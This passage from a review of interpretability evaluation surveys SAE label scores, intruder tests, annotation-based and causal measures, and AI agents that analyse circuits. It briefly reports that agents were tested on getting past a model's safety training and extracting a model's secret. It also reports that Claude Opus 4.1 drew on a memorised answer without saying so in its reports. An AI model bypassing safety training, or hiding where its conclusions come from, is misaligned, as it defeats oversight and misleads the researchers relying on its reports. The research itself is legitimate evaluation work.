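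The paper also recommends that every evaluation report the text collection, how the researchers selected examples, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Chen's results suggest that evaluations should also report how the software cut and marked the passages. They should also name the scorer and give its prompt, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* kept the scorer fixed and so could not measure its influence.

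Researchers also need a random baseline for claims about what a model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted SAEs alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and comparing them on each measure separately. This comparison shows how much of a score depends on the SAE's own training. Randomising the model, as Heap and colleagues did, instead shows how much comes from the text and the structure of the network. Researchers need neither baseline if they only want to know whether the label "cancelled events" fits feature 4112.

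Scores can still be used to compare two SAEs if both come from the same layer of the same model and the researchers use the same texts, explainer, scorer and way of building the tests, because most of the distortions then affect both. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M moved by only about 0.02 between draws, so a difference of 0.10 over a few hundred features would be hard to attribute to the draw. A difference in simulation scores from a single draw would mean little, and so would a difference between scores from two papers with different pipelines. Even under equal conditions, a higher score shows only that the labels predict activations better, which could happen because one SAE has more features for single words.

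Many published differences are too small for this standard. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for an SAE with about 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with about 16,000, both from Gemma 2 9B. When Chen used Llama 3.1 70B to score about 190 features from each, the larger SAE scored 0.025 lower, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the differences in marks changed the gap by only 0.004, so the shortcut does not explain the disagreement. The two evaluations used different features, passages and labels, and such choices can reverse a gap as small as 0.03.

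## Can interpretability be measured without labels?

A label's score depends on the feature, the label and the scorer, so a low score does not show which one caused it. Some researchers therefore leave out the label and test whether a unit's responses have something in common that people can recognise. Others compare units with concepts that people have already annotated, or change a unit and measure the effect. These methods don't require a written description, but they still rely on human judgement at some stage.

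### Finding the odd one out

The best-known test of this kind comes from research on topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. Researchers used to judge a topic by reading its most probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, turned this into a task with a right answer. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight online workers then tried to find it. Most people would pick "apple" from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. If a topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess and will be right about one time in six.

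Wrong answers also showed which words seemed out of place in a topic. The top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" instead of the true intruder.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted the test to SAE features in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. Each question has five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The software marks the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so researchers can test weak and strong activations separately.

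For the invented feature 4112, a question might contain four passages about cancelled events and one about a museum's opening hours. A reader could pick out the museum passage without deciding whether the feature represents "cancelled events" or "something not taking place". Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating text, even if nobody can put the difference into words, so they don't have to assume that every meaningful feature has a short description. But a high score doesn't help choose between rival labels.

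On 105 features, people found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features much as people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but were mostly lower. An earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025), reported nearly the same results for 56 features (65% and 0.85).

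The people tested were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and the features came from a language model with only 135 million parameters. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, but each person answered only three to five questions per feature. With so few questions, chance would probably have kept the correlation well below 0.87 if they had answered different ones, so they presumably answered the same ones. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect which questions were easy rather than which features were clear.

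The position of the marks may also reveal the intruder. If a feature's marks always fall on nouns, a random mark on "the" identifies the intruder regardless of what the nouns mean. This would resemble the shortcuts that Chen found in fuzzing tests, and Paulo and Belrose do not report a control for it.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. If a feature had a single meaning and were either on or off, a model could only guess which passage was the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak passage among four of the strongest 51% of the time, which means many features are not that simple. It found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong passage may have looked like the best example of the pattern the model saw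 in the others.

Having a language model read every passage is expensive, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a small embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that are similar if the passages are similar. The score measures whether passages that activate a feature are closer to each other than to other passages. In the 2025 version, it had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's accuracy at finding intruders. For the 2026 version, they fine-tuned a larger embedding model, which did much better:

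| Automatic measure | Uses a label | Correlation with people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before fine-tuning | No | 0.42 |
| Embeddings, after fine-tuning | No | 0.78 |
| Odd one out, by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing, which relies on labels, agreed with human judgement about as well as the best measures without labels. Dropping the label therefore does not bring the score closer to human judgement, though it does remove some arbitrary choices, such as how to prompt the explainer. The fine-tuned embedding model still depends partly on labels, because it was trained on about 300 features that Paulo and Belrose chose for having labels that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection.

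### What happened to topic models

Testing topics on people takes time and money, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words a and b appear close together than they would by chance:

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If each word appears in 1% of the stretches and both appear together in 0.1%, the NPMI is 0.33. Two very rare words that only appear together score 1, the maximum. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

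Early studies found that this score correlated with human judgements of the topic models then in use. Researchers later developed neural topic models, which learn topics differently. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on these newer models. All of the papers claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically tested the topics on people.

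Hoyle and colleagues then had at least 15 crowdworkers judge each topic from one older model and two neural ones. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in its topics, but they rated the older model's topics higher. Even on the best automatic measure, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in people's judgements.

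The formula can reward rare words that appear in the same contexts, which helps explain this. Participants said they knew the words in the winning model's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two. But the human tests had flaws too. One topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", which makes sense for a newspaper's property listings. Only 23% of people found the intruder, perhaps because "taxes" already looked out of place.

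In this case, researchers validated a score on one kind of model, then used it to choose the best models of another kind without checking it again. The same could happen with SAE scores, since Paulo and Belrose's comparison with people covers a single small model. But the precedent doesn't show that SAE scores have failed. NPMI only counts words, whereas a language model reads whole passages. The rank correlation of 0.83 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people is also much higher than the correlations Hoyle and colleagues found for topic scores, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The precedent is still a good reason to repeat the comparison with people for each new kind of unit, especially once researchers start designing SAEs to score well.

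### Replacing the person who looks at images

For image models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the forced-choice test in which people predict which of two photographs activates a unit more. They replaced the person with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each photograph, the program calculates s, its average similarity to images that strongly activate the unit minus its average similarity to images that barely activate it. The probability of a correct choice is then

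p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s₁ − s₂)))

where s₁ belongs to the photograph with the higher activation and s₂ to the other. If the two values are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α sets how quickly p rises as the values move apart. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across the 767 units that people had judged in the 2023 study. Because the human results are noisy, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only about 0.82. They also picked the untested units with the highest and lowest scores in two models and had 236 people take the forced-choice test. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

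They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. In one network they tracked during training, interpretability jumped during the first pass over the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones.

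The method still depends on human judgement. The developers of the similarity program had fine-tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike, and Zimmermann and colleagues set α using human results for 5% of the annotated units. The score also shares the limits of the original test, which uses images from the extremes of a unit's range. The network they tracked during training scored above chance even before training began, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's strongly activating images look alike, but not that the network learned this pattern or uses it.

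### Comparing units with annotated concepts

Researchers can also collect the human judgements in advance. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses images in which people have already marked concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit and concept, the method compares the area where the unit is strongly active with the area that people marked:

overlap = area in both / area in either

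If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. Nobody has to interpret the unit's top-activating examples, but the method can find only concepts on the annotators' list. A unit that responds to something missing from the list will score poorly, however clear its pattern is.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use annotated photographs to test SAE features of image models. Some photographs show birds, with their colours and patterns annotated, and others show everyday scenes, with their objects annotated. For each concept, the researchers look for up to three features that together are active on the images with the concept and inactive on the rest. They allow combinations because an SAE may split a concept, for example into one feature for umbrellas on beaches and another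 for umbrellas in streets.

A feature can match a concept for the wrong reason. One that responds to water, for example, might match "duck" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on in the edited image, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is

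score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

where the change for one pair is 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 100 pairs the features for the added attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, while those for the removed attribute switch off 30 times and on 5 times. The averages are 0.35 and −0.25, so the score is 0.60.

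Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained SAEs and random activations, which both scored close to zero. But an existing measure of whether similar images activate a feature barely distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. This is another reason not to treat visual similarity alone as evidence of what a model has learned.

Larger dictionaries often did worse on the paired images. Klotz and colleagues tested sizes from 128 to 4,096 features. For one SAE design, the match with the bird annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on the paired images peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four designs eventually declined as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary has more candidate features for each concept, so presumably more of them match for the wrong reason. These dictionaries are much smaller than those used for language models, so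 the results are weak evidence about the best size for language models.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the annotations. If annotators overlooked spots on some birds, a feature that detects every spotted bird would score lower because some of its correct detections would count as errors.

### Defining what an attention head does

Attention heads are easier to describe with numbers because an attention pattern is already a table of numbers. For example, researchers could call a head a "previous-token head" if, at 90% or more of the positions in a large text sample, it gives the preceding token more attention than any other token. A program can check this for every head in a model, and anyone who uses the same texts will get the same answer.

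The definition still involves choices. Suppose head A always gives the preceding token 40% of its attention and divides the rest equally among twelve others. It meets the definition at every position, although most of its attention goes elsewhere. Head B gives the preceding token 95% of its attention at four positions out of five and none at the fifth. It fails, although its average is 76%. If the definition instead required an average above 50%, B would pass and A would fail. The count is objective once somebody has chosen a definition, but it doesn't show which definition is better.

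A single percentage can also hide a pattern. Luger and colleagues found a head that connected the two parts of a year, but only for years up to 1986. A program that counted how often the head did this in ordinary text would have reported one number that didn't show the cut-off. Researchers also have to suspect that a behaviour exists before they can define it, and they often get such ideas by looking at attention patterns.

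### Changing a unit and measuring the effect

Causal tests change a unit and measure how the model's output changes. Suppose a model gives "because" a probability of 0.30 after "The ferry is cancelled", and this probability drops to 0.12 when a researcher switches off feature 4112. The researcher can tell from the drop that the feature matters for this prediction, without reading the feature's top-activating examples.

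But as with the "Texas" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect does not show what the feature means, because several labels would predict the same drop. A unit can even affect the output without representing anything in particular. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, although the cable carries no information about the tune. To find out what a unit represents, researchers have to compare its effects across many prompts and check which outputs stay the same.

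*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of eight measures for comparing SAEs, includes a test of this kind called RAVEL. It measures whether one fact can be changed without changing related facts. For example, copying some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others.

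RAVEL avoids the problem of naming a feature by having researchers choose the concepts in advance. They decide, for example, that "country" and "language" are separate, and the method searches for features that can change one without the other. As with annotated images, it can only test concepts that somebody thought to include.

Features with large effects are not necessarily the easiest to understand. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang et al., 2026) studied steering, in which researchers amplify features to change what a model writes. Among the features most effective for steering, it found almost no correlation between interpretability and usefulness. A test of a feature's causal effect therefore cannot replace a test of whether people understand it, or vice versa.

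### Do the numbers measure the right thing?

Olah and Jermyn's objection to premature metrics applies to all of these measures, because a metric is useful only to the extent that it tracks the property researchers care about. For example, researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reproduce a model's activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that those that did better on this comparison did not reliably do better on other measures. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on this comparison but best on five of their eight measures, including several that test whether an SAE separates different concepts.

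Only one of the eight measures uses written labels. Another, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a text's sentiment. A third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. Researchers switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising the profession.

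These measures are hard to check on a real language model because nobody knows its true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-creator of SAEBench, built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them. He then added a perfect SAE that used the true directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. A good measure should rank this SAE first, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR at its standard setting. When SCR switched off 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs generally got lower scores, with a correlation of −0.64.

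On a real model, Gemma 2 2B, scores on SCR and a related measure that also involves switching off features both fell as the SAEs were trained, when 500 features were switched off. Taken literally, this would mean training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure. Both were among the benchmark's causal tests, so a measure is not necessarily valid because it involves intervening on features.

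Sparse probing was more reliable. Its scores rose with the quality of the artificial SAEs, and a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure in the audit. But even this version was poor at distinguishing SAEs that differed in only one setting, which is the comparison developers most often need. On several other measures, the best of four such settings changed each time Chanin retrained the SAEs with a different random seed.

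The artificial test itself assumes that a model's activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If real models represent some concepts differently, an SAE could pass the test and still miss them. Chanin also could not use the test to check label scores or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model. Heap and colleagues recommend treating common SAE measures as useful but insufficient.

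The objection matters less when the number is itself what researchers want to know. For example, they can directly count how often a head attends to the preceding token, or remove a feature and measure how much the output changes. The objection matters most when the number is a proxy for something else, such as whether people can understand a feature, because only tests with people can establish that the two are linked. Paulo and Belrose tested this link for the odd-one-out test, but with only about a hundred features from one small model.

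## Can AI agents take over the whole analysis?

Labels and scores describe units one at a time. To learn how a model arrives at an answer, a researcher also has to choose an experiment, read the result, revise the hypothesis and choose the next experiment. An AI agent is a language model that works through such a loop by itself, calling software tools and reading their output. If agents could do this reliably, people would need to inspect far fewer plots and example texts.

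### From labels to experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, an early example of such an agent, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). In the labelling pipelines of Bills and colleagues and of Paulo and colleagues, people choose the experiments and the language model interprets the results. MAIA also designs the experiments. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, agents of this kind study neurons in image models by generating and editing images and measuring how the neurons respond.

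For the invented feature 4112, an agent could write a sentence about a storm that disrupts nothing, measure the activation, and use the result to decide what to test next. Someone who just reads the dashboard can see how the feature responds to such a sentence only if the examples include one.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent did no better than the one-shot pipeline, but other researchers report gains. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a model write a label from a feature's top examples, then revise it up to four times. The agent tested each label on 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and ranked the labels on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4.

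These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each original label is ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first about 80% of the time by chance, or somewhat less often if the revisions closely resemble each other. Individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the original label mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is in informal French, and all four ranked above the original.

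*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports that agents that experiment on new texts predict the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One seemingly opaque feature turned out to respond to parallels between concepts. Some features may therefore look uninterpretable only because nobody has experimented on them.

### Grouping by measured effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping of an attribution graph's units into supernodes, which can take a person one to two hours, by measuring what each unit does on the prompts under study. Their units are neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate two lists of numbers:

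influence of input token i on the neuron = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

influence of the neuron on output word j = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here f is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and yⱼ is the model's score for output word j. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a neuron's activation might depend mainly on "Dallas" and raise the score of "Austin".

Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. If a is the similarity of the input lists and b the similarity of the output lists, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

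s = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both draw on "Dallas", so that a is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so that b is 0. The formula gives 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45, and the two might then be put in the same group. Switching off that group would remove both opposite effects, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the group does nothing.

A standard clustering algorithm forms the groups, but a person still chooses how many (64 for a set of questions about capitals). Language models then write one label for what drives each group and another for its effect on the output. A scorer tests the labels by simulation, predicting influences instead of activations.

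To test the labels, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already made by hand for the Dallas prompt, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". A human expert and the language models described the same eight groups:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language models | 0.774 | 0.812 |

This table compares descriptions, not groupings, so it doesn't show that the automatic groups match human ones. It also favours the models, because each of their scores is the best of 20 attempts. Choi and colleagues' comparison of neuron labels had the same problem.

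Interventions provide better evidence about the groups. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off an automatic group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the probability of "Texas" was 93.4%. Both effects fit the labels, although most other groups had little effect on their own.

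A second example shows how a label can still mislead. In one prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's ridiculous advice and asks about five leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, though about a fifth of the answers no longer made sense. Suppressing another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", lowered the rate to zero. This second group acts mainly at the last token before the answer, and Arora and colleagues think it helps the model follow instructions in general. A reader who inferred from the label that urgent reminders cause the bad advice would therefore probably be wrong. Although the label fitted the prompts and suppressing the group had a large effect, a person had to notice that the label was probably too specific.

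### Grouping by description

The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* is simpler. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five activating texts and the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, merges duplicate groups, and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

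The researchers compared these groups with human ones on 15 graphs, using two automatic tests. In the first test, a language model reads a group's description and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to that group. When the pipeline grouped only the top 50 features, which made its groups about the same size as the human ones, the model was right 81% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 67% for the human groups, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second test, the model picks out texts that activate a feature in the group. It was right 82% of the time for both kinds of group, compared with 50% for guessing.

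The first test favors the pipeline because it checks whether the features in a group have similar descriptions, which is how the pipeline groups them. A person might group two features with different descriptions because they do the same job on that prompt. The equal result on the second test is more informative, but neither test shows whether the groups explain the model's answer.

The researchers ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, it found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. In two of the other three cases, a manual check found relevant features that the pipeline had missed.

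On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The pipeline ignores the features' layers, their positions in the prompt and the arrows between them, all of which a person would use. The capital questions may also be unusually easy. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and can use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to predict which group to look for. The fact that 36 + 59 = 95 is much less useful for predicting how another model does the sum.

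Cheap annotation also makes it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. At $0.05 per graph, annotating 1,000 would cost about $50. The researchers annotated that many graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork" and, in a longer continuation, named a river. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many good examples they contained.

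Other researchers rely less on label scores. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few test prompts. They then ran 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the groups had the predicted effect in all four subject areas tested.

In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) have agents answer a plain question, such as whether a prediction depends on an irrelevant cue, by following the arrows of an attribution graph. They tested the agents on finding such cues, uncovering something a model has learned to keep secret, and getting past a model's safety training. On all three tasks, the agents did at least as well as specialised methods that don't use the graph. Success on these tasks is easier to check than the quality of an explanation, because it is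 clear, for example, whether an agent has found the secret.

### Repeating six published analyses

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time, but in circuit analysis, researchers try to explain how a model performs a whole task. A well-known task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers have identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that do this together, including some that detect the repeated name and others, called name movers, that copy the remaining name to the end.

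Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. The circuits came from four small or older models and had 8 to 64 parts each. The agent was given the parts of each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could check attention patterns and which words a part's output pointed towards, and it could replace a part's output with its value on a different prompt. In each round, it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14 tool calls per part.

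For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in a single prompt. GPT-5 then matched every explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Both systems agreed with the human experts often but not consistently. The agent could choose its own experiments, but it did no better overall than the single prompt.

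This might mean that the extra experiments were useless. But Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison itself.

### Why matching the published answer is not enough

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues therefore measured the head's attention on 150 texts from the Pile. The head attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases, far below the 90% in the definition suggested earlier.

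The earlier researchers were explaining one task, so their label could still be roughly right for its prompts, but it suggests a general behaviour that the head does not have. An agent that accurately reported the weaker pattern would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label. Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in another circuit, where several heads did not consistently behave as their shared label implied.

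The agent may also recall the answer instead of finding it through experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for "Mary and John" without running any experiments, it listed specific heads and what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also seemed to have memorised the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports would have had no reason to suspect recall. For less famous circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

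To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves:

(1 − α) · true result + α · shuffled result

The systems' accuracy fell sharply when α exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If they were only reciting a remembered paper, their accuracy should not depend on α. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, and the test cannot show whether the systems could still detect the pattern through the noise or were filling the gaps from memory.

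Comparing only the final answers also hides how a system reached them. The agent tried sentences in which both people act, and one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. These tests could show whether a head tracks people or grammatical roles. The one-shot system could not run them, but it received the same credit when its conclusion matched.

### Swapping heads that should do the same job

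Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends separately from the weights that determine what it writes. After each swap, they measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

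A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The standard silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.67. A score near 0 means that the head would fit equally well in either group, and a negative score means that it would fit better in the other one. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

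| Task and model | Random groups | Human experts | Agent | One-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

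The experts' groups scored higher than random groups on every task, and usually higher than the groups made by the agent or the one-shot prompt. But the experts' best score was only 0.21 out of 1. Their groups may be less uniform than the published descriptions suggest, or the test may be too harsh. Two heads in different layers can do the same job but receive their input in different forms, and swapping their weights would then disrupt both.

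The test also checks only the groups, not their labels. A group of heads that all copy names would get the same score if it were labeled as copying verbs. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the best of several runs, since the agent's groups vary a good deal between runs.

### Circuits with a known answer

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful and remembered answers by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One transformer calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input *c, x, a* gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One part of this model detects each "x" and another averages the results. The 84 circuits have 163 parts in total, and the programs show what each part does.

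Khan and colleagues' agent observes a part, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. They also tried the agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B. They had worked out the roles of the circuit's ten parts with their own interventions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
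|---|---|---|---|
| Overall task described correctly | 75% | 83% | 63% |
| Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% |
| Llama parts explained correctly, out of 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

Each model had a different weakness. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably but planned weaker tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best descriptions of the small artificial circuits but explained seven of the ten Llama parts wrongly. It often treated a part as the cause of the answer because the part's output resembled the answer. The Llama result covers only one circuit, but it shows that a high score on artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary models.

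Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, using the same Claude model but no prescribed procedure. It described the overall task correctly 76.7% of the time, as often as their own agent did, but it tested its explanation with an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct description therefore doesn't show that the agent examined the network.

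The obvious remedy is to grade the agent's method as well as its answer, but methods are harder to grade. In one case, an agent guessed that a part of a model detects spam by combining earlier tokens. It planned to disable the part on spam words and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the part matters for detecting spam, but not that it combines earlier tokens, so the plan got only partial credit.

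Two people and two language models graded 110 descriptions and 110 plans, and Khan and colleagues kept the stricter human grade and the stricter model grade for each item. The models agreed well with the people on descriptions (kappa 0.75) but less well on plans (0.48). The two people also agreed with each other less on plans (0.46) than on descriptions (0.80), so the lower agreement on plans doesn't show that the models were worse judges than people. People don't yet agree on what makes a test sound, so there is no stable human standard for a model judge to match.

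### Agents built on newer models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received a concept, such as "Portuguese" or "tax filing", and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write its own texts and measure which features were active on them. The researchers then compared its choice with a reference feature from Neuronpedia.

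The agents were good at finding selective features, which separate texts expressing a concept from similar texts that don't. Kimi K3 scored 92.9 for selectivity and the reference features scored 98.9, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. But the best agent scored 31.5 on steering, which measures how much more the model expresses the concept when researchers amplify the feature, while the reference features scored 57.8.

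The researchers conclude that the agents lag in causal testing, but the agents couldn't do any, because they could measure activations but not amplify a feature before submitting it. Some of the reference features also came from a public list of features chosen for steering. The gap mainly confirms that you can't tell from a feature's activations how well it steers the model.

The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are more revealing. On the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", found that the feature responded to those too, and correctly rejected it because it detected the letters "cat" rather than the concept. But on "Portuguese", the same model wrote matching sentences in three languages and chose a feature that was more active on the English one (4.50) than on the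 Portuguese one (3.81). An agent based on GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for medical symptoms. Its candidate feature had an activation of 70 on a patient history without any symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible.

In these cases, the agents wrote the right comparison but misread it. A person could catch such a mistake in seconds by looking at two numbers. These mistakes will probably become rarer, since agents based on generally stronger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

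Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, automate the work from the first idea to the final check. To test their system, they gave it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design and run its own experiments. Three human experts rated the reliability of its work at 83% to 92%, depending on the aspect, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code's. Two language models that judged the same work also ranked the system first, but by smaller margins. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at noticing subtle errors of method, though people may also use a wider range of scores.

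The system also did original research. It studied how Pythia-1B responds when a prompt says that someone holds a false belief, such as James thinking the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head reduced the model's accuracy about the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three others reduced its accuracy about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised its accuracy about beliefs to 1.00. The system called all four heads "belief heads" and proposed a theory of belief.

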